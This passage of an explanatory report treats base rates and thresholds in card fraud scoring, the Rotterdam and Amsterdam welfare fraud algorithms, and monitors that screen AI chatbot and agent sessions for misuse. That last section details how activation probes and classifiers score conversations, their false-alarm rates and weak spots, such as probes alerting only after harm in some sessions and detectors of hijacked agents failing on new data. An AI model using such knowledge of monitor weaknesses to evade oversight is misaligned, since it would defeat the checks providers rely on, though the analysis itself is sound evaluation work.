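Automatic declines depend heavily on the separation, and also on the base rate. At a separation of 2, only about 40 payments in a million would score above 50%, and 25 of those would be frauds. If the separation stayed at 3 but the base rate fell to the official 0.015%, the share of frauds scoring above 50% would drop from 27% to 8%.

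The size of the review band may depend on staffing. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) states that most fraud systems send alerts for the riskiest payments to investigators, who have time to assess only a few. If investigators could review only 1,000 of the band's 4,657 payments, they should take those with scores above about 19%. They would find 305 of the 645 frauds in the band.

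### A threshold for each payment

Fixed bands ignore the size of the payment, which affects the threshold, as in Elkan's example of a bank. Suppose a review costs €3 and always reveals whether a payment is fraudulent. Passing a payment of A euros without review loses p × A on average, where p is its calibrated score. A review is therefore cheaper when

p > 3/A

This is the cost rule with a false alarm costing €3 and a miss costing A − 3, because a miss avoids the €3 review.

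Declining a payment outright saves the €3 but may turn away a genuine customer. Let c be the cost of declining a legitimate payment, including lost fees and annoyance. An automatic decline then costs (1 − p) × c on average, which is less than the cost of a review when

p > 1 − 3/c

The table assumes that c is €5 plus 5% of the amount. The cost figures are invented, but €36 and €76 are the real average amounts for all card payments and for fraudulent ones.

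| Amount | Review if the score is above | Decline if the score is above |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 30% | 45% |
| €36 | 8.3% | 56% |
| €76 | 3.9% | 66% |
| €1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |

The review band widens at both ends as the amount grows. The bank should review a large payment on slight suspicion, because more money is at risk, but it should be almost certain of fraud before declining one without a review. For payments below about €7, a review is never worth its cost, so the bank should either pass or decline them.

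Thresholds like these don't work with inflated scores. If the class separation is 3 and the base rate is that of the card dataset, a bank using a threshold of 8.3% for €36 payments would review or automatically decline 0.34% of payments. If it applied the same threshold to scores from a model trained on balanced data, without correcting them for the base rate, it would review or decline 24%.

The score at which a bank should review a payment also depends on whose losses it counts. According to the EBA and ECB, cardholders and other users of payment services bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024. A bank that ignored their share would review a €36 payment only if its score was above 13%.

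### When fraudsters change tactics

The prior-shift formula is exact only if the distribution of signals within each class stays the same. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to make their payments look ordinary. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) warn that fraudsters change their strategies over time and that customers' habits also change. Two days of payments from 2013 cannot show either of these changes.

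The EBA reports that strong authentication reduced the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, but criminals now often target exempt payments or trick people into authenticating fraudulent payments themselves. Such manipulation rose from 6% of card fraud by value in early 2022 to 9% in late 2024. It accounted for 74% of fraud by value in 2024 for credit transfers, which people use for larger sums. Payments made through manipulation are probably harder to detect because the real customer makes them, often on their usual phone.

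Suppose a model is calibrated when the average fraud is 3 standard deviations from the average legitimate payment, and fraudsters then change their methods so that the gap falls to 2. The base rate and the legitimate payments stay the same. A payment with a stated risk of 50% now has a real risk of 25%. The share of frauds with a stated risk above 5% falls from 64% to 26%, so the bank lets through most of the fraud it used to stop or review. The prior-shift formula makes no adjustment, because the base rate has not changed.

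The bank also learns late that fraud has changed. Investigators label only the few payments they review, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that labels for the vast majority arrive later. Until then, investigators mostly review payments that resemble the old kind of fraud.

### Tracking the base rate without labels

Even if signals stay the same, a bank needs to know the new base rate before it can correct its scores. It can estimate this rate from unlabelled payments using a form of expectation–maximization (EM). The bank starts with scores based on the old base rate and averages them across recent payments. It uses the average as its new estimate of the base rate, corrects every score to match, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. The method relies on calibrated scores averaging out to the base rate.

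*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests EM on models that choose among user-supplied options. It uses five labelled text datasets and simulates new class frequencies by resampling, so each class's examples stay the same. For Jev, a commercial model, EM reduced the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where the error had been highest. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much further.

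Card fraud is a harder case for EM. At a base rate of 0.1% and a separation of 3, legitimate payments contribute about three-quarters of the sum of all calibrated scores because there are so many of them. If holiday shopping makes ordinary payments look slightly more suspicious, EM may overestimate the fraud rate. When fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, fewer payments have high scores, so EM lowers its estimate of the fraud rate and reduces every score, although the amount of fraud is unchanged.

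### Limiting the share of false flags

A bank may prefer a guarantee that, on average, no more than, say, 10% of its flags will be wrong. Conformal selection is a family of methods for providing such guarantees by ranking each new case's score against the scores of labelled cases, then choosing how many to flag. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail for a common version if negatives are rarer in the labelled data than in the new population. With 20% negatives in the labelled data and 80% in the new population, almost 40% of flags can be wrong when the target is 10%.

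In large samples, the worst-case share of wrong flags is the target times the new share of negatives divided by the old share, as long as the target is below the old share. If a bank used balanced data to set a 10% limit on wrong flags for payments like those in the card dataset, up to 20% of its flags could therefore be wrong.

Another version compares new payments only with labelled legitimate ones, so its limit on the average share of wrong flags holds even if the base rate changes. But it needs many legitimate payments. With k of them, the smallest p-value it can give any payment is 1/(k + 1). Choi shows that the method must then flag either nothing or at least a minimum number of payments. For a million new payments and a 10% limit, the minimum is 36 if the bank kept all 284,315 legitimate payments in the card dataset. If it kept only 492, the minimum is about 20,300. A million payments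 would contain only about 1,730 frauds, so at least 91% of the flags would be wrong whenever the method flagged anything. To keep the average within the 10% limit, it would have to flag nothing most of the time.

Neither version is safe if legitimate payments start to score higher. In Choi's worst-case examples, a tiny fraction of unusual negatives pushes the share of wrong flags towards 100%, and the more labelled negatives the method uses, the smaller that fraction can be. Choi's remedy is to label a random sample from the new population and compare cases with that sample. Nearly every card payment in such a sample will be legitimate, so this is a practical way to learn how legitimate payments now score but a slow way to learn about new kinds of fraud. To find 100 frauds, a bank would need to check about 58,000 random payments at the card dataset's base rate, or about 650,000 at the official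 rate for 2024.

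## Welfare fraud investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Fraudulent card payments are rare, but many look different from ordinary ones. Unlawful welfare payments are more common and harder to recognize. Perhaps one in five people on welfare in Rotterdam receives more than the law allows, yet their records look much like those of other recipients. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which recipients to investigate. In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model that screened new applications.

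Both cities knew that such systems could go badly wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the national government, which had used an algorithm to build risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud. The government resigned over this in 2021.

### A threshold through a crowd

Consider a hypothetical city with 30,000 welfare recipients, a base rate of 20% and a separation of 0.5, which gives an AUC of 0.64. Under the equal-variance normal model, the negatives have a median calibrated score of 18%, and 95% of them score between 8% and 37%. The positives have a median of 22%, and 95% of them score between 10% and 43%.

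| Whom the city investigates | People | Positives found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 50% | 65 | 35 | 54% |
| The top 10% by score | 3,000 | 1,091 | 36% |
| A random 10% | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |

A threshold of 50% misses more than 99% of the 6,000 positives. To carry out 3,000 investigations, the city has to lower the threshold to 31%. Investigating the people with the highest scores then finds almost twice as many positives as choosing people at random, but 64% of the investigations still find nothing.

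Nearly 2,900 recipients score between 28% and 34%, close to the 31% line. Adding two percentage points to everyone's score would raise the share above the line from 10% to 14%. A slight error in one group's scores can therefore greatly change how many of its members the city investigates.

### Rotterdam's blind trial

Rotterdam built its model with the consulting firm Accenture. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's own account, describes training the model on investigations dating back to 2007. An early version associated living in Suriname or Breda with often being paid unlawfully. Investigators had entered those addresses after discovering where the people really lived, so the addresses reflected the outcome the model was meant to predict. The team then reconstructed each record as it stood just before the investigation.

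In a test on past investigations, about 90% of the 500 people a corrected version ranked highest had received unlawful payments. But about half of all the people in the test had too, and the team warned that the result would not carry over to recipients in general.

In 2017 the city ran a better test. It drew one random group from the 1,000 recipients with the highest scores and another from all recipients, and didn't tell investigators which group each person was in.

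| | High scores | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |

The city concluded that the model worked. The difference in terminated benefits is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on total hits is weaker, because with so few people the true advantage could be from about −2 to 22 percentage points.

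If there were about 37,000 recipients, the two hit rates imply a separation of only 0.19 and an AUC of 0.55. The city had earlier investigated 771 randomly chosen people, with a hit rate of 24%. Using that as the base rate raises the estimated separation to 0.33 and the AUC to 0.59. In the laboratory, by contrast, one version had a recall of 59% and a false positive rate of 24%, which imply a separation of 0.94 and an AUC of 0.75.

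One likely reason for the drop is that nearly all the past investigations had begun with a signal, such as a tip. Officials had recorded far more contact with the people they investigated, including an average of 29 appointments, compared with 11 for all recipients. The model may have partly learned to recognize people officials already suspected. Everyone in the high-scoring trial group had appeared in the city's fraud records before, even if only because of a tip, compared with 31% of the random group.

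People may also have contact with officials before they leave welfare for work or study. Before the trial began, 8% of the high-scoring people on the city's lists had left for these reasons, compared with 3% of those chosen at random. The team suspected that the model was unintentionally predicting these departures too.

### What journalists and auditors found

Rotterdam later ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients a year and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021. The city supplied the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed training data in a file of charts.

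The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, some of which were comments on a person's appearance. According to internal documents, the model was only 50% more accurate at finding fraud than random selection. One outside expert judged from its performance curve that it was "essentially random guessing". That is slightly too harsh if the 50% figure is right, because the model's hit rate would be 31%, compared with 21% for random selection. That improvement would still correspond to an AUC below 0.6.

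To isolate the effect of one characteristic, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, changed only that characteristic, and scored both copies. The average score was almost 0.02 higher when they made everyone a woman than when they made everyone a man. This small difference made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top tenth of scores, as expected when many people score close to the threshold. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth as people with good Dutch. Changing several characteristics at once had a larger effect, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

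These experiments show what raised the scores, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. The journalists had no outcomes for the people in the data, so they couldn't compare error rates between groups. The patterns also differed between versions. In the 2017 trial, women made up 44% of the high-scoring group but 58% of the random group, so that earlier version seems to have favoured women.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics and bias the results. It also warned that recipients could not find out how the algorithm had affected their selection. Rotterdam suspended the model later that year. The city told the journalists that its own tests had also found bias, and that no version could ever be entirely free of it.

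### Selective labels

Rotterdam's training data had the selective labels problem because they covered only people someone had chosen to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare, hiring, medical testing and financial auditing among the other fields where the problem arises.

The simplest resulting error is in the base rate. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data were positive, compared with 21% in a random sample. Age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56. If the base rate had been the only difference, the correction used for card payments would convert these scores to actual risks of 18% and 25%. The city told staff that the scores were hard to interpret and used them only to rank people, and a base rate error does not change the ranking.

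Selection can also distort the ranking. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women are positive, tips are right 60% of the time and random checks find 20%. If three-quarters of the women in the training data were investigated because of a tip, but only a quarter of the men, then 50% of the women and 30% of the men in the data will be positive. A model trained on these cases will rank women as riskier, although the true risks are equal. Correcting for the base rate would still leave women ranked higher.

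Some groups may be almost absent from the training data. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's recipients, so Braun and colleagues expected to find about 880 of them in the data, but found 52. The model nevertheless relied on age more than on anything else, and gave young people higher scores.

Using the model to select people for investigation can then reinforce its mistakes. If the city checks only high scorers, it never learns that some low scorers were positive. Rotterdam's developers warned of this loop in 2018, saying that people once suspected would have difficulty escaping suspicion, while groups the city had overlooked would remain overlooked.

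Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied the loop in insurance claims. In their simulations, an insurer that always investigated the claims with the highest predicted risk could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it checked. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, appeared to solve the problem. They also proved that an insurer can update its model as if the claims had been chosen purely at random, provided the choice depends only on what the insurer has already learned. Their proof assumes that the recorded characteristics determine each claim's chance of being fraudulent. A neighbour's tip breaks that assumption if it reflects something the neighbour saw that isn't in the file.

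### What random audits cost

In a random audit, every recipient has the same chance of being checked. The share of positives estimates the base rate among all recipients, and the city can compare scores with outcomes to measure calibration and AUC. If the chances differ but the city knows them, it can weight the results by counting each person who had a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten people.

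Random audits lower the hit rate. Suppose officials in the invented city set aside 500 of the 3,000 investigations for a random audit. The audit would find about 100 positives, compared with 157 among the 500 lowest-ranked people who would otherwise have been investigated. The city would therefore find about 57 fewer positives, about 5% of the total. But it could estimate the base rate to within 3.5 percentage points and the AUC to within about 0.06, which is enough to detect a useless model but not to check calibration in small groups.

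When separation is weak, random audits give up few positives, because the model wasn't finding many more than chance. Weak separation also makes the compromise that Revelas and colleagues propose less attractive. If the invented city chose all 3,000 people in proportion to their scores, its hit rate would be 23%, barely above the 20% from a random draw.

About 400 of the 500 people in the audit would have done nothing wrong, and the city would have no particular reason to suspect them. But choosing people by lottery spreads the burden of being audited evenly, while choosing them by risk score can place it on the same people year after year.

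By 2018, Rotterdam had completed about 1,000 of a planned 3,000 random investigations in one part of the city, with a hit rate of 16%. It kept 500 of the results for testing, which could reveal the model's weakness. It added the rest to its training data, but they did little to correct that weakness because cases from older investigations far outnumbered them.

### Fraud or mistake?

Rotterdam's developers chose unlawful payment rather than fraud as the target because they couldn't always establish intent from the records. They counted a case as positive if the city had reclaimed money, ended the benefit or adjusted it. Someone who forgot to submit a form could therefore be counted the same way as someone who hid a job. The rule didn't specify that an adjustment had to be downwards.

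The definition determines the base rate. If one in five of the invented city's positives had acted deliberately, the base rate for fraud would be 4% instead of 20%. With the same separation, 8% of the people in the top 10% by score would be fraudsters, so labelling the whole group suspected fraudsters would be wrong for 92% of them.

Investigators' habits also affect hit rates. Rotterdam's random samples had hit rates of 16%, 24% and 31%, a wider range than chance alone would easily explain. The samples covered different people, but the city also suggested that investigators had changed how they made decisions.

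### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a simpler design, with 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits, and an algorithm whose workings people can inspect. The model did not use sex, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and officials made the final decision.

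The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. If 7% was the true base rate and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 meant a real risk of about 9%.

The original model also separated the two classes only weakly. In test results published by Lighthouse Reports, it flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and 26% of those who did not. For non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 59% and 44%. These rates imply separations of about 0.5 and 0.4, close to the invented example. With a base rate of 7% and a separation of 0.5, the 0.56 threshold would flag 24% of applications, more than three times as many as caseworkers did.

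Amsterdam considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. Other measures of error can conflict with this one, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts review the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. It also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which is unusual.

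| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the original model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applicants who warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for applicants whose papers were in order. In the next test, the gap between nationalities nearly vanished. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

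The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, and says raising it would have been an easy remedy. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it couldn't have made the evidence stronger. With a base rate of 7% and a class separation of 0.5, almost no applicant has a real risk above 50%.

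The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be noise. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that proved heavily biased. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

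Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision".

### For and against scoring

The cities argued that better selection would spare honest people from investigation. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, and more than half of its investigations of applications still find nothing wrong. Catching an overpayment early also prevents a large debt later. Amsterdam predicted that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, still says that the model can assess applications better than staff can, although it did not do so in the pilot.

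Rotterdam expected to save about €2 million a year by investigating the 3,000 people with the highest scores. But its trial covered only the top 1,000, and the hit rate should be lower further down the list. Even among those 1,000, the trial suggests that scoring would prevent only about ten needless investigations in every 100.

Critics doubted that the screening was worth the intrusion. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, called Smart Check disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In Rotterdam, the trade union FNV (2021) and a civil rights group asked the city council to halt profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful, and to help recipients with their paperwork instead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare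 but haven't applied.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an advisory committee took a middle position: it would allow profiling under strict conditions and in combination with random samples. The committee accepted missed appointments and age as criteria, but rejected neighbourhood, sex, low literacy and caseworkers' views of a person's assertiveness. It also considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people selected. Above all, it wanted cities to treat mistakes first as a failure of the system and to use the check to help people. It would permit more profiling if cities did this.

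The cost rule suggests that a helpful check might need no profiling. If a needless check did only a ninth as much harm as a missed error, the threshold would be 10%, and 93% of recipients in the invented city would be above it, so the city could offer the check to everyone. If a needless investigation were as harmful as a missed error, the threshold would be 50% and the city should investigate almost nobody. With separation this weak, a model can change the decision for many people only when the threshold lies between 10% and 50%.

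## Monitors for misuse of AI chatbots and agents

A welfare office can investigate one recipient in ten, but a company that runs an AI chatbot has far too many conversations for its staff to read. Software therefore scores them first for signs of misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or descriptions of plans to hurt someone. Such conversations are probably much rarer than unlawful welfare payments, but what people type is much stronger evidence of misuse than a welfare file is of an unlawful payment.

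### How providers score conversations

Some monitors are text classifiers, language models that read the user's request, the chatbot's reply or both. A classifier as capable as the chatbot can double the cost of running it. An activation probe is cheaper. It is a small classifier whose input is the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers the chatbot already computes while processing text. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and added almost no cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

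### From a cautious answer to a police report

The mildest response to a high score is a refusal or a more guarded answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would share less information that could be misused. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence. People who seek child sexual abuse material may face a warning, a temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal of their account, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*.

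The most serious cases go to the police. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he planned to kill his former girlfriend. An automatic system flagged the chats, OpenAI staff reviewed them, and the company informed the FBI. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. OpenAI reports threats against other people but not threats of self-harm.

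Anthropic also makes such reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two reports to police in six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for either.

### What providers publish about rarity

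OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Nobody outside the company can calculate how rare such cases are without the number of conversations scored and reviewed. Calculating how many referrals were justified would also require their outcomes. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027.

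Anthropic has published more useful figures for its screen against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the screen refused 0.05% of queries in a December 2025 test on real Claude traffic. The base rate of harmful queries may be different, because some of the refused queries were harmless and the screen may have missed harmful ones. But the refusal rate limits how accurate the screen could have been at a given base rate. If the base rate was 0.01%, at most one refusal in five was correct. If it was 0.1%, the screen missed at least half of the harmful queries.

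In earlier tests, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This approach limits refusals, much as other thresholds limit staff time, without accounting for the relative harm of false alarms and missed misuse.

For Google's rule, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and the miss rate on attacks, with ten times as much weight on the false positive rate. The weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so the rule treats a single miss as much worse than a single false alarm despite the tenfold weight. In effect, it flags a prompt if its signal is at least ten times as likely for an attack as for an ordinary prompt. At a base rate of 0.01%, a prompt exactly at that threshold has a risk of about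 0.1%, which implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Test sets that are half harmful

Developers need many harmful examples to measure recall, so they make them a far larger share of a test set than of real traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that detects when an outsider has diverted an AI agent from its user's task. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

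As with balanced card data, the mix of harmful and safe requests in the test set inflates both the hit rate and F1, the harmonic mean of hit rate and recall. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 88.8% on user requests for a classifier that the AI company Reflection AI built to review logged conversations. Of the 3,195 test requests, 46% were harmful. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.6% of the safe requests, and the F1 then implies a recall of about 91%. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a base rate of 0.1%, the hit rate would be 0.8% and the F1 1.5%.

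### Five evaluations at lower base rates

Reflection AI also built a probe for cyber misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested it on 6,282 recorded agent sessions. A language model had labelled 45% of these sessions as containing something harmful. They set a strict threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in separate validation data, and a loose one to flag at most 5%. On the test data, the strict threshold caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and the loose one caught 94.1%.

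The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91.4% of short attack prompts. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, studied a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The 2,332 test messages were synthetic, and about half were harmful. A message counted as flagged if the service recommended action. In English, recall was 88.6% and the false positive rate was 1.3%. The study was independent in design, but the company that commissioned it was working for the service's vendor. Recall fell to 68% on a small set of messages written by a language model other than the two that wrote most of the test, so the 88.6% figure may be too high.

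Ovalle and colleagues also set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe test items. At those thresholds, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. Abbasi and colleagues set their thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One of their detectors, a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.88, caught 77.1% of attacks in a test set where half the sessions were harmful, and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions.

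The table uses Bayes' rule to convert these results into hit rates.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Hit rate at 1% | Hit rate at 0.1% | Hit rate at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 57% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Alfano and colleagues, strict | 80.2% | 0.98% | 45% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Tuzhykov, English | 88.6% | 1.3% | 41% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Ovalle and colleagues, responses | 93.2% | 5% | 16% | 1.8% | 0.19% |
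| Alfano and colleagues, loose | 94.1% | 5.44% | 15% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Ovalle and colleagues, requests | 78.6% | 5% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | 77.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

At the loose setting, 93% of the cyber probe's flags in its test set were correct, but only 2% would be correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

Tuzhykov reports hit rates at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which is still unusual. In three of the six harm categories, the service flagged no harmless English messages, so the simple formula gives a hit rate of 100% at any base rate. But each category had fewer than 120 harmless messages, too few to exclude a false positive rate of 3.2%. Tuzhykov therefore combined the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false positive rate, which gives a hit rate of about 20% for those three categories at a base rate of 1%. For social engineering,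 where the service did flag harmless messages, the hit rates are 8%, 32% and 50% at the three base rates.

A monitor that does well at one threshold can do much worse at a stricter one. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 87% of harmful requests when it could flag 10% of safe ones, but only 47% when it could flag 5%. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, which left few useful thresholds in between. A provider might need to flag only 0.1% or 0.01% of safe requests, which is a much stricter limit than either one tested.

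### Difficult and ordinary conversations

Some of these hit rates are too low, because test sets often contain harmless material that resembles misuse. Alfano and colleagues also ran their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions between real users and AI agents, some as long as a million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.09% at the strict setting and 0.56% at the loose one, about a tenth of the rates in the main test.

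If recall stayed the same, the strict setting would have a hit rate of 47% at a base rate of 0.1% and 8% at 0.01%. These figures are uncertain because the false positive rate of 0.09% is based on only three sessions, and the true rate could be between 0.02% and 0.27%.

In the equal-variance normal model, the probe's results at both thresholds in the main test imply a separation of 3.2 between misuse and harmless conversations. When the harmless conversations are the coding sessions, the results at both thresholds imply a separation of about 4. A single separation value therefore describes the probe well at both thresholds, but that value depends on which harmless conversations the probe has to distinguish from misuse. A provider whose customers are security professionals should expect a separation closer to 3.2.

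Abbasi and colleagues found the same dependence within one test set. At a base rate of 2%, their logistic regression had a hit rate of 12% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% if all were chosen to look suspicious. Recall may not carry over to new data either, since none of the detectors they trained on one benchmark ranked sessions from another better than chance.

The next table shows what different responses would involve in a million conversations, assuming a separation of 4 and a base rate of 0.01%. The thresholds are invented, but they follow the cost rule in being higher for responses that do more harm when they are wrong.

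| Response | Threshold | Conversations flagged | Harmful ones among them | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | 0.1% | 5,100 | 92 | 1.8% |
| Review by staff | 5% | 250 | 67 | 27% |
| Report to police | 50% | 47 | 38 | 82% |

A hit rate of 1.8% may be tolerable if the only consequence is a vaguer answer, but it would be indefensible for police reports. Staff who read a conversation add evidence of their own, however, so a case could justifiably reach the police even if its automatic score was well below 50%. Like baggage screeners, these reviewers are looking for rare targets and may miss some for the same reasons. The last row is the least certain because it depends on how many harmless conversations score more than four standard deviations above the average, and no study described here has tested enough harmless conversations to measure that.

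### Many checks in one session

An agent may work for hours, so a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 0.01%, this chance is 1% after 100 checks, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000.

In practice, false alarms cluster in certain sessions. A session about network security may cause several, while one about web design causes none. Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action. At the loose setting, their probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions and 5.44% of the sessions themselves. Their other figures imply an average of about 13 chunks per harmless session, so if errors were independent, the probe would have flagged about 10% of those sessions. The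 actual figure is roughly half that because of the clustering.

How a monitor combines its token scores also affects how often it flags harmless prompts. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested adds up the highest scores that any token receives, so extra tokens can raise the total but never lower it. It flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The design they selected first averages scores over windows of ten tokens, which stops one stray token from causing an alarm. It flagged 1.2% of the long prompts.

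A provider can account for repeated checks by setting the threshold on whole sessions, as Alfano and colleagues did, so that the limit of 1% or 5% applies to the session however many checks it contains. It can also score each session only once, at the end. Three language models used this way flagged between zero and three of the 3,217 coding sessions at the loose setting, but a score at the end comes too late to stop harm during the session. Even with continuous scoring, the probe's first alert came after the first harmful chunk in 28% of harmful sessions.

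When account bans depend on a monitor's flags, false flags can accumulate over months of use. Suppose a harmless user has 500 conversations, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one flag is 22%, and the chance of two or more is 2.6%. Waiting for a second flag before acting therefore protects most harmless users, but not a virologist whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the monitor.

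### Verifying a rate of one in 10,000

Suppose a provider wants to show with 95% confidence that its monitor flags no more than one harmless conversation in 10,000. By the rule of three, the provider needs to test the monitor on about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 conversations, and two raise it to about 63,000.

A monitor that only just meets the standard would almost always fail this test, and one with half the allowed false positive rate would pass only 22% of the time. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 100 false alarms, which requires about a million conversations.

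The published tests are much smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's screen increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude conversations. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size could only have shown that the false alarm rate was below 0.06%, and the test on 3,217 coding sessions could only have shown that it was below 0.09%.

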